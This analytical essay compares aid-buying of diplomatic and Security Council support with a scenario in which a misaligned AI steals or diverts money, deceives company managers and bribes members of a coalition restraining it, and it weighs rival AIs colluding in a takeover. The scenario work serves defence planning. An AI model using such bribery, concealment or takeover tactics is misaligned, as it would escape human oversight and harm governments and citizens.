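Beijing could outspend Taiwan on any of these states, but it may not think they are worth the price. It already has relations with more than 180 states, and a dozen small ones would add little, while Taiwan has far more to lose from each departure. This can explain only part of the pattern, because Taiwan has also refused to pay what some allies asked.

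A client may also do better with the poorer patron. Suppose Beijing offers a single payment of 100, while Taiwan pays 20 a year. Ignoring interest, a client gets more by staying with Taiwan if it expects the payments to last more than five years. Beijing could promise 25 a year instead, but it has less reason to keep that promise once the client has switched and Taiwan has stopped bidding. Switching can also end trade benefits. After Honduras switched, its shrimp farmers lost duty-free access to Taiwan, one of their main markets.

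Some of Taiwan's diplomatic allies also receive support from the United States. Palau and the Marshall Islands give it military access under long-term agreements, and in 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion over twenty years for them and Micronesia. Micronesia has a similar agreement but recognises Beijing, so American money doesn't by itself determine which government a country recognises. The Vatican, another of Taiwan's allies, probably cares more about the position of Catholics in China than about aid.

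The 12 states that still recognize Taiwan did not switch in response to earlier offers, so they are probably harder to buy than the ten that left. The sums that won over Costa Rica or the Dominican Republic may therefore be a poor guide to what Beijing would have to pay now.

### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

Votes in the UN Security Council provide better evidence on prices, because states join and leave the council on a fixed schedule. The ten non-permanent members serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Each has less than 0.2 per cent of the council's voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index. That small share would make them hardly worth bribing, but seven of them together can block a resolution.

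Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared American aid to developing countries during their time on the council with aid to the same countries in other years between 1946 and 2001. Countries received 59 per cent more aid while on the council. Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Members received about 170 per cent more aid in the third of years with the most coverage and almost nothing extra in the third with the least. They estimated the gain at $16 million a year on average and $45 million in the years with the most coverage, in 1996 dollars.

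Countries campaign for seats years ahead without knowing whether a crisis will come up during their term, so the kind of country that wins a seat cannot easily explain the link between aid and busy years. Aid rose in the year of election and returned to about its earlier level after the term ended. If membership had simply drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the extra aid should have lasted longer. Aid from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, rose by 63 per cent in busy years, and every director of the agency since 1947 had been American.

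The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. The 59 per cent figure is only borderline significant. Kuziemko and Werker entered years without aid as $1 so they could use logarithms. This makes a change from nothing to a small grant count as an enormous percentage rise. When they left those years out, the gain in busy years fell to about 40 per cent, and members received about 41 per cent less than usual in quiet years. The dollar figures appear to come from applying the percentages to average aid of $26 million. A few large recipients pull up that average, so a typical member probably gained less.

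We can also learn little about rivalry from the prices. The United States may have paid more in a busy year because another power was bidding, or just because it wanted the votes more. Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether aid changed votes. Governments usually know how a vote will go before they call it and rarely put forward a resolution that would lose. In early 2003, for example, the United States and France were courting the same rotating members over the invasion of Iraq, and the resolution to authorise the invasion never came to a vote.

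### When one patron disappears

The end of the Cold War removed one of the world's two main patrons. Before then, a client that disliked one side's offer could turn to the other. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it.

Soviet clients lost their income when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Cuba's economy shrank by about a third. But these countries had lost their own patron. The effect of losing a rival patron has to be measured among the West's clients, which could no longer threaten to switch sides. Western donors' aid fell from about 0.33 per cent of their national income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997. The drop fits the theory, but many donors were also trying to reduce budget deficits at the time.

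McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* cites further evidence that donors raised their demands. Dunning found that aid did more to promote democracy after the Cold War than during it, and Bearce and Tirone found that donors enforced their conditions better. Others found that donors spent more on democracy programmes and on technical help, which rulers cannot easily hand out to supporters.

The number of conditions does not follow the same pattern. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, counted the conditions that the World Bank attached to its projects in Africa. The average rose from 6.5 in 1980 to a peak of 36.5 in 1988, while the Soviet Union still existed, and stayed at 20 or more in almost every year until 2007. Debt crises had forced many governments to ask for emergency loans in the 1980s, and the Bank demanded economic reforms in return.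 The loss of the Soviet alternative may therefore have changed what donors asked for, and how seriously they meant it, more than the number of conditions they set. No comparison group can settle the question, because the loss affected every client at once and much else in world politics changed at the same time.

### Chinese loans and the World Bank's conditions

A new rival patron should make donors less demanding if losing one makes them more so. China became a large lender to Africa after 2000 and usually asks for no political reforms. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, for example, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted the country to open up its public finances in return for help with reconstruction. Angola instead accepted a $2 billion loan from China, backed by oil and repayable over 17 years.

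Hernandez used data on 54 African countries to test whether the World Bank responded to competition from other donors. Countries that had received more Chinese aid tended to get World Bank loans with fewer conditions a year later. Aid from established Western donors had no such effect, and after 2000 French and British aid were associated with more conditions. This suggests that an additional lender helps a borrower only if that lender competes with the Bank.

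The published version of Hernandez's paper (2017) states that countries received 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, but this is probably a misreading of the results. The table in the working paper appears to show changes in the number of conditions, since if the figures were percentages, each additional policy area covered by a loan would more than triple the number of conditions. On this reading of the table, nearly tripling Chinese aid is associated with about 0.15 fewer conditions, or 1 per cent of the conditions on a loan that has 15. Going from no Chinese aid to $47 million a year, the average for a low-income African country, would be associated with two or three fewer conditions.

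The estimate also rests on only 126 observations and is no longer statistically significant when the model includes fewer control variables. It becomes significant again once aid from other new donors is included, but Kuwaiti aid is then associated with more conditions, which is hard to explain by competition alone.

McLean studied World Bank loans worldwide from 2004 to 2017 to see whether borrowers could credibly threaten to turn to China. Borrowers that voted more like China at the UN, or had more Chinese aid projects, accepted fewer conditions. Each additional Chinese project was associated with about 1 per cent fewer conditions overall and 3 per cent fewer on public administration, where the Bank often asks for transparency. A moderately large shift away from China in UN voting (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an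 average of 2.1 for loans that had any such conditions.

This could be partly coincidence. The average number of conditions per loan fell from 12 to 8 over the period, while Chinese lending grew. McLean allowed for a single change in 2012, not for differences between individual years, so a general decline in conditions might look like an effect of China. Countries that voted more like the United States also received fewer conditions, which points to favouritism by the Bank's largest shareholder as well as outside competition. McLean notes that Clarke and Dolan found no effect of Chinese aid on the Bank's conditions. Competition probably gives some borrowers better terms, but the effect looks modest.

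### Rulers and their populations

A patron can pay the ruler instead of the whole country. In 2014 Guatemala's former president, Alfonso Portillo, admitted in an American court that he had taken $2.5 million from Taiwan in return for continuing to recognise it. Taiwan said Honduras had requested about a thousand times as much in 2023. Prosecutors in El Salvador accused a former president, Francisco Flores, of misusing $15 million in Taiwanese donations, some of it meant for earthquake victims, but he died before his trial. When the ruler alone decides, competition from a second patron may only increase the bribe the ruler can demand.

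Aid that reaches the treasury need not help the population either. Vreeland and Dreher ask whether the favours that Security Council members receive help their countries, harm them or make little difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reported in 2010 that countries elected to the council had economies 3.5 per cent smaller after four years than comparable countries that were not elected, and became less democratic. The harm was greatest in countries that were not already democracies. Council seats are not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of countries that win elections.

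Looser loan conditions can help or hurt a country's citizens. If a government avoids having to publish its budget, its officials gain and its citizens probably lose. If it avoids having to cut spending during a recession, many citizens may be better off. Hernandez counts conditions, and so treats both cases as the same benefit.

### How patrons limit the bidding

Clients can keep asking for more, so a patron has to consider what its other clients will learn from each payment. Taiwan had 14 allies when Honduras asked it to double its annual payment of $50 million. If all 14 had demanded and received the same increase, Taiwan's bill would have risen by $700 million a year. Taiwan had reason to fear this, since Paraguay's president had publicly asked for $1 billion of Taiwanese investment only months earlier.

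Some clients sell the same loyalty more than once. Nauru broke with Taiwan in 2002, returned in 2005 and left again in 2024, although the headline of Proceso Digital's *Desafío* (2026) claims that no country has ever returned after breaking with Taiwan. A client can also take money from both sides at once, much as some voters do. Kyrgyzstan had received about $450 million from Russia before it let the Americans keep their base. Russia then withheld the $1.7 billion it had promised for a dam. Patrons can protect themselves by paying in instalments, as Montesinos did with Peruvian legislators.

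Rival powers can also make their help depend on what a client accepts from others. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals deal with Chinese companies, worth at least 90 per cent of the country's annual output. It would have lost a large programme of debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments if it had kept the deal unchanged, so it cut the Chinese loan to $3 billion in order to take help from both sides.

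Threats are often cheaper than bids. If Beijing keeps tourists away from a small state, Taiwan has to pay that state as much as it lost to restore the balance, while Beijing loses only its own travel firms' business. Beijing restricted package tours to Palau in 2017, but Palau has kept its ties with Taiwan. The United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. It has used the same method on Taiwan's behalf, through a 2020 law that encourages the government to reduce its dealings with states that undermine Taiwan.

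A patron may also demand more after it has won recognition. Papua New Guinea has recognised Beijing since the 1970s, but in July 2026 it announced that it was closing Taiwan's unofficial office in the country. AsiaOne's *China suppressing Taiwan 'everywhere', vice president says of PNG pressure* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice president blamed Chinese pressure.

A second patron can protect a client from the first patron's threats if it is willing to replace what the client would lose. The World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda in 2023 over a law against homosexuality, and Uganda turned to China for help, including a proposed $150 million loan for digital infrastructure. The Bank resumed lending in 2025 with the law still in force. African Arguments' *The Beijing of It All* warns against giving China too much credit for this, and a loan of that size would have replaced little of the Bank's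 lending.

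## Could governments and firms outbid a resource-rich AI?

The evidence on bidding for political support comes from lobbies, parties, companies and states, all run by people. No comparable record exists for an AI, so any answer about one is scenario analysis. This section considers a misaligned AI that has money to spend and wants to break up a coalition of governments, companies and other bodies that restrains it. The AI makes offers to some members, and the others try to keep those members in the coalition.

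### How much each side could spend

An AI might earn money, steal it, or influence how a company spends its own. According to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026), hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, so this was not an AI raising money for itself, but it shows how much one theft can bring in.

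The table compares that sum with company spending from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and federal accounts from *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion |
| The same companies' planned capital spending for 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion |
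| US federal deficit, fiscal 2026 | $1.99 trillion |
| US federal spending, fiscal 2026 | $7.40 trillion |

The American government spends $6.3 billion, the size of the theft, in less than eight hours, and the four companies invest that much in under three days. Governments can also borrow. The American deficit grew by $217 billion in one year, about 34 times the amount stolen.

Defenders could spend only part of these totals on a coalition. Interest on the federal debt alone took $1.36 trillion, and the companies have already promised much of their capital spending to builders and chip suppliers. Still, a large company can find several billion dollars for something it badly wants. Paramount promised to pay $7 billion if regulators blocked its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

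An AI could eventually earn more than it could steal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, and that such systems could generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. If a million copies each earned $20,000 a year after costs, they would bring in $20 billion a year. That money would normally go to the company running them, so the AI would have to divert it or run copies on its own computers. Pay would also fall if enough copies competed for the same work.

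An AI might instead persuade or deceive a company's managers into spending on its behalf. The company would then be funding the AI's bids when it should be bidding against them. The sums could be large, since one per cent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is $2.2 billion.

Buying the support of pivotal groups has often cost far less than any of these sums. At the prices Montesinos paid, $6.3 billion would have covered bribes to Peru's legislators, judges and television channels for nearly 150 years. That sum is also about 25 times what the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on the 2026 American midterms. To win a particular group, an AI therefore only has to offer more than the government is prepared to spend on that group at the time, even if the government is richer overall.

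A misaligned AI might be willing to spend everything it had, since money is of little use to it if humans shut it down. Governments should be equally willing if their own survival is at stake, but they may not realise in time that it is. The AI's early spending could look like ordinary lobbying over a regulation, and few finance ministries would commit billions to oppose that.

### A coalition of 20 bodies

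How much the defenders need depends heavily on how many members the coalition can lose before it fails. The figures in this example are original calculations, not published results. They use Groseclose and Snyder's one-round model, except for the last column of the table, which uses the rule from Dekel and colleagues' model, in which buyers can respond to each other's offers. Suppose 20 bodies have agreed to restrict an AI, and none has its own preference about staying.

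If the agreement needs the support of at least 11 of the 20 bodies, the AI must win over ten to break it. Defenders who move first must therefore make each body cost the AI a tenth of the most it would pay in total. Protecting all 20 takes twice that maximum. If the agreement needs all 20 bodies, the AI has to win over only one, so each must cost the AI its full maximum, and the defenders need 20 times that amount.

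If the AI moves first and 11 of the 20 bodies must hold, it has to stop the defenders from winning back 11. It can offer each of the 20 bodies one-eleventh of the most the defenders would spend, for a total of about 1.8 times that maximum. If all 20 must hold, the AI only needs to match the defenders' maximum, and it can offer the whole amount to one body.

| Bodies that must hold | Departures that break the agreement | Defenders' multiple if they move first | AI's multiple if it moves first | Defenders' multiple if both sides can keep replying |
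|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 17 | 4 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

*Each multiple shows how much one side needs compared with what the other would spend.*

Against an AI with $6.3 billion, defenders who moved first would need $12.6 billion if 11 bodies had to hold out, and $126 billion if all 20 did. Large governments could raise either sum. Against an AI with $370 billion, they would need $740 billion in the first case and $7.4 trillion in the second, as much as the American government spent in fiscal 2026. A coalition that needs every member to hold out could therefore lose to an AI with a small fraction of its members' resources.

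An agreement that can survive nine departures may still have one member it cannot lose, such as the only supplier of an essential component. Defenders who move first must then give that member as much as the AI would spend in total, and each of the other 19 members a tenth of that amount, which adds up to 2.9 times the AI's spending. An AI that moves first only needs to offer the supplier as much as the defenders are willing to pay.

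Loyalty reduces what the defenders must pay, but it helps a robust coalition much more than a fragile one. Suppose the AI would spend $10 billion, and each of the 20 bodies would want at least $600 million to leave even if nobody paid it to stay. If 11 bodies must stay, the defenders need to raise the AI's price for each body to $1 billion. They add $400 million per body and pay $8 billion in total, instead of the $20 billion they would pay without loyalty. If all 20 must stay, they still pay $188 billion instead of $200 billion.

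### Promises of a share in everything

An AI that expected to control everything after winning could promise more than any rival owns, because it would pay from what it won. A political party can similarly fund promised benefits from public money after winning an election. The AI's opponents can offer only what they already have or can borrow.

Suppose the AI expects to control resources worth 1,000, while the defenders own 100 between them and would spend it all. If the defenders need 11 of the 20 bodies to hold and the AI moves first, it needs each body to value its offer at slightly more than 9. If the bodies trust it completely, it can promise them about 182 in total and keep the rest.

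A body will discount the AI's promise if it doubts that the AI will win, or that it will pay after winning. Even if the AI gave away its entire 1,000, it could promise only 50 to each of the 20 bodies, so it fails unless they think the chance of being paid is at least 18 per cent. If stopping the AI requires all 20 to hold, it can promise the whole 1,000 to one body, and a 10 per cent chance is enough.

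A larger prize lowers these thresholds. If the AI expected to control 100,000, the bodies would need to see only a 0.18 per cent chance of payment. But few people value a prize in proportion to its size. A minister who would be rich for life with a share of 10 may hardly care whether the AI promises 10 or 10,000, so she would still want good odds.

The AI may also become less likely to pay as it gets stronger, because an AI powerful enough to take everything could probably break its promises too. Thane Ruthenis argues this in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), saying that humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, check that it would comply, or trust any tool it gave them for checking. Forethought sees a similar risk for people who help someone stage a coup, because the new ruler could later replace even close allies with AI systems.

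Paying in advance removes this doubt, but the AI can then spend only what it has now, and its enormous offers remain hard to believe. It could try to make them believable by first paying small sums on time, but a record of keeping small promises is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could punish it.

Doubt about the AI's promise protects a coalition only if its members expect it to hold. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to each body while it lasts and nothing once it breaks, and the AI's promise is worth only 0.1 after discounting. A body should stay if its departure would break the agreement, but if it expects the agreement to break anyway, it gains 0.1 by leaving. As in the penny scheme, a very weak offer can work if nobody thinks their own choice matters. Money from the defenders may not help much at that point, since an AI that took everything could take that money too.

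### Why defenders may not bid

Each defender may wait for the others to pay. Suppose a safe defence costs 20, and each of 20 governments would lose 5 if the agreement broke. Together they would lose 100, so the defence is worthwhile, but no single government would pay 20 to avoid losing 5. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 1, but each would still prefer the others to cover its share.

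Conditional pledges can help, because if no government has to pay until the pledges reach 20, none risks wasting money on a fund that is too small. A government with 60 at stake might also pay the whole bill itself, although the others would then have little reason to contribute. But if the agreement needed every member, defending it would cost 200. The governments together would lose only 100 if it broke, so even a perfectly organised group would let that happen.

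Secret offers make the problem worse. Defenders who can't see the offers must protect every weak point in advance, which puts them in the position of a buyer who has to move first. If they promise to match any offer a political body reports, they encourage false reports. Taiwan had a similar problem with allies who could ask for more money by citing rival offers from Beijing.

If both sides pay up front and everyone knows that the governments are richer, the AI may not bid at all, since it would expect to lose its money. Concealing its resources removes one disadvantage of being the weaker buyer, because the governments can't tell how much they need to spend to protect their support. The AI may still stay out if it can see that they are much richer.

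Bribery is also illegal, and the law may restrain the defenders more than the AI. A government that follows its own laws cannot give a legislator cash to stay loyal, and a company that did so would risk prosecution. The AI cannot go to prison, although the people who act for it can. Governments can lawfully reward some coalition members, such as by giving aid to another state or a subsidy to a company, but these rewards usually need public approval and may take months.

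The defenders may not know they are bidding against an AI. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a company head who gains power with the help of secretly loyal AI systems. From the outside, this would look the same as an AI using the company head and planning to turn on him later. In both cases, other governments might see only an ambitious businessman with money to spend.

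### What defenders have besides money

A government can punish bodies for leaving the coalition as well as pay them to stay. A penalty of 1 raises the bribe needed to win a body over by as much as a payment of 1, and the coalition spends little on penalties if nobody leaves. If only one secret defection in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be 10 to have the same effect.

Members could also put up deposits that they would lose by leaving. In the example with 20 bodies and an AI willing to spend 10, if the agreement needed 11 members to stay, a deposit of 1 from each of the 20 would protect it without outside money. If it needed all 20 to stay, each would have to deposit 10, which many might refuse to do. Penalties that the coalition collects later are less reliable, because the coalition may not survive if the AI wins.

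Prosecution works best against an AI that needs human helpers. Each helper is a possible witness, and a government can offer leniency to the first one who comes forward. An AI may therefore have to pay people for the legal risk they take as well as for their support. Its opponents can raise that cost without knowing whom it has approached.

Seizure directly reduces the AI's budget. ABC News reports that by 12 November 2026 the American government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money. The Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. Later that month, the department began proceedings to seize more than $1 billion (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*).

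Freezing a buyer's money is especially valuable to defenders who must move first, because each frozen dollar saves them $2 if 11 of 20 bodies must hold, or $20 if all 20 must. A buyer with the full $6.3 billion would force them to spend $12.6 billion in the first case and $126 billion in the second. Freezing $2.7 billion would cut those sums to $7.2 billion and $72 billion.

More than half the stolen money was still beyond the authorities' reach, though. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that the hackers were still laundering it and that security firms had noticed new automated methods. Seizing money is also much harder to justify when an AI has earned it lawfully, or when it belongs to a company whose managers chose to support the AI.

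Governments can also punish the AI itself. Thompson lists fines, limits on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and loss of money the AI has put up as a guarantee of good behaviour. In Thompson's model, the threat works only if punishing the AI harms people less than tolerating what it did. Dependence on an AI can therefore weaken a government's threats long before the AI is strong enough to resist them. Suppose a bribery campaign does $3 billion of harm, but shutting down the AI would cost the businesses that rely on it $30 billion. The government may then do nothing, and an AI that foresees this has little reason to behave.

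Governments and parties can offer some things that an AI could provide only through people it had already won over. A party can offer a safe seat or a ministry, and a government can legally protect someone who reports a bribe. Many officials would refuse to betray their country or colleagues for any bribe an AI could plausibly offer. But an AI that needs ten bodies out of 20 can ignore the ten most loyal, and one that needs a single body can look for the least loyal. The average official's honesty may therefore matter less than how many disloyal members the coalition can lose without failing.

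### Whether rival AIs would bid against each other

Another AI might have enough money to compete even if governments did not. People disagreed about whether it would after Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In one of its endings, misaligned AIs take control from humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that humans would have better defences than the scenario assumed.

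In the comments on Kokotajlo's response, Lukas Finnveden argued that if no aligned superintelligence existed, several misaligned ones would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of three such AIs might get 80 per cent of future resources, instead of a third, by helping humans defeat the other two.

If the three AIs were certain to win together, and the first AI would get nothing if an alliance with humans failed, the humans' offer would appeal to it only if that alliance had at least a 42 per cent chance of success. Here the humans are the buyers and the first AI is the pivotal group. The other two AIs could respond by offering it a larger share of the spoils. It would then gain whichever side it chose, while the humans might have to give up more than the original 80 per cent.

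Tom Davidson thought humans had a good chance of making such a deal. A single AI that sided with them could expose the others. Humans could also use courts and other legal institutions to make their promises believable, while AIs planning to seize power would show one another that they were willing to lie and break the law. A few people might be able to make the offer without everyone's agreement, and an AI with modest wants might accept a small share of future resources.

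Finnveden supported offering deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the AIs to find ways to communicate, and thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would credibly offer large shares of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI was being truthful if each accused the others. The AIs would not need to trust one another's promises if they could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover.

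Kokotajlo expected power to be too concentrated by then for a rival to make much difference. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies had stayed within three months of the leader during very rapid progress. But he thought making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed tolerable, because a takeover might require years of building factories and other infrastructure.

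Similar training may also make AIs less likely to oppose each other. Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies might use much the same methods and data. But Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 Response* that the scenario underestimates how much an AI might fear that its successor would have different goals. An AI with that fear might side with humans who wanted to delay the successor, even if it did not oppose AIs from other companies.

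The evidence on whether rival AIs would compete or collude is mixed. China and Taiwan competed for diplomatic allies, stopped for several years, and then resumed. The language models in Affonso's experiments varied greatly in how readily they cooperated. Neither case is close to a contest between superintelligent systems, so it would be unwise to rely on either outcome.

Governments can affect whether there are rivals. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the leading company lobbies the government to combine all American computing power into a single project. The stated purpose is to stay ahead of China, but the merger removes the competing AIs that might have exposed the plot. Having several projects would preserve the chance of a rival bid, but they could also pressure one another to release unsafe systems, and a rival AI that won might treat people no better than the first.

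### Economic reasons for an AI to hold back

Thompson gives more than one reason why an AI too strong for anyone to punish might not take everything. One is that AIs compete for people who can move to a rival. Even if people can't leave, because the AIs collude or one AI dominates the rest, a patient AI would tax them instead of seizing all they have, since people who expect to lose everything produce less.

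If the payoffs are the same, the AI needs to be equally patient whether people respond to seizure by moving away or by producing less. But people who can leave for a less greedy AI are better off after a seizure than people who cannot.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance. Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying their goods and 3 from ignoring them. It will pay in advance if a delivery in the next period is worth at least 60 per cent as much to it as a delivery today. An AI that values the future less than that leaves people alone, and they live on what little they produce.

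In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, have no rival to turn to, and face an AI that cares little about the future. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan.

This reasoning applies better to people who produce goods than to those who provide political support. An AI has a reason to treat a farmer well next year if it wants her next harvest. But a legislator's vote to lift a restriction may be worth nothing to the AI once the restriction is gone, so it could have no reason to reward the officials who freed it. The point about payment in advance also applies to political support, since an AI can't steal a vote that nobody has cast yet.

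Thompson also assumes that people can produce enough to justify the resources they use. An AI might leave mining to people, even if it could mine better, because its computing power had more valuable uses. But people also need land and energy to live. If machines could use that land and energy more productively, the AI would gain less from trading with people than from using those resources itself, and it might take them. This resembles Mohseni's limit on the human share, which falls as an AI needs less human cooperation.

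An AI that needed nothing from people could still harm them, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that had no use for anything they owned or produced.

### When an AI no longer needs supporters

Outbidding a buyer for a pivotal group's loyalty offers protection only while the group remains pivotal. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. A buyer whose machines could do officers' work might have no need to bribe them, however expensive their loyalty is today.

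Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but it also considers misaligned AI systems that pretend to be loyal. A leader might seize power with their help and then lose it to them. In that case, the AI would not have to buy the support of an army or a parliament, because the leader would have replaced both with AI systems before discovering that the systems were disloyal.

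The argument assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that governments and armies have adopted it widely. Until both are true, an AI may need people to give it access to computers, weapons or political authority. During that period, it has the most reason to bribe people, and defenders have the most to gain from outbidding it.

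As machines replace soldiers and officials, the bidding would shift towards the people who control the machines. There would be fewer of them, so they would be easier to watch, but a buyer would also have fewer people to win over. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. A buyer would then have to win over several companies or commanders instead of one.

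People could also lose their bargaining power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service. If AI provided all of these, governments would have less reason to respond to the public. The paper compares this with *rentier states*, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

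The change could begin in the economy. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour. If AI took over most work, Kulveit and colleagues expect that workers would have less income to spend as consumers and less leverage in strikes. AI companies would gain money that they could use to influence politics and win rules that favoured further automation.

In the coalition of 20 bodies, each government might gradually come to depend on taxes from AI companies, and each company on AI labour. They could then abandon the restrictions one after another without taking a bribe, so rival buyers would have no offer to match. The governments that seem best able to outbid an AI might also lose interest in doing so, since successfully defending the restrictions would cut their own revenue.

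Kulveit and colleagues argue for this mainly from incentives and historical comparisons, so its speed and extent are uncertain. People could also try to secure ownership of AI companies, or legal rights to a share of their income, while governments still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain wealthy through ownership or redistribution even as they lost influence. But people who contributed little to the economy or the army would have less to offer in return for keeping those rights, and no obvious way to make a government honour them.
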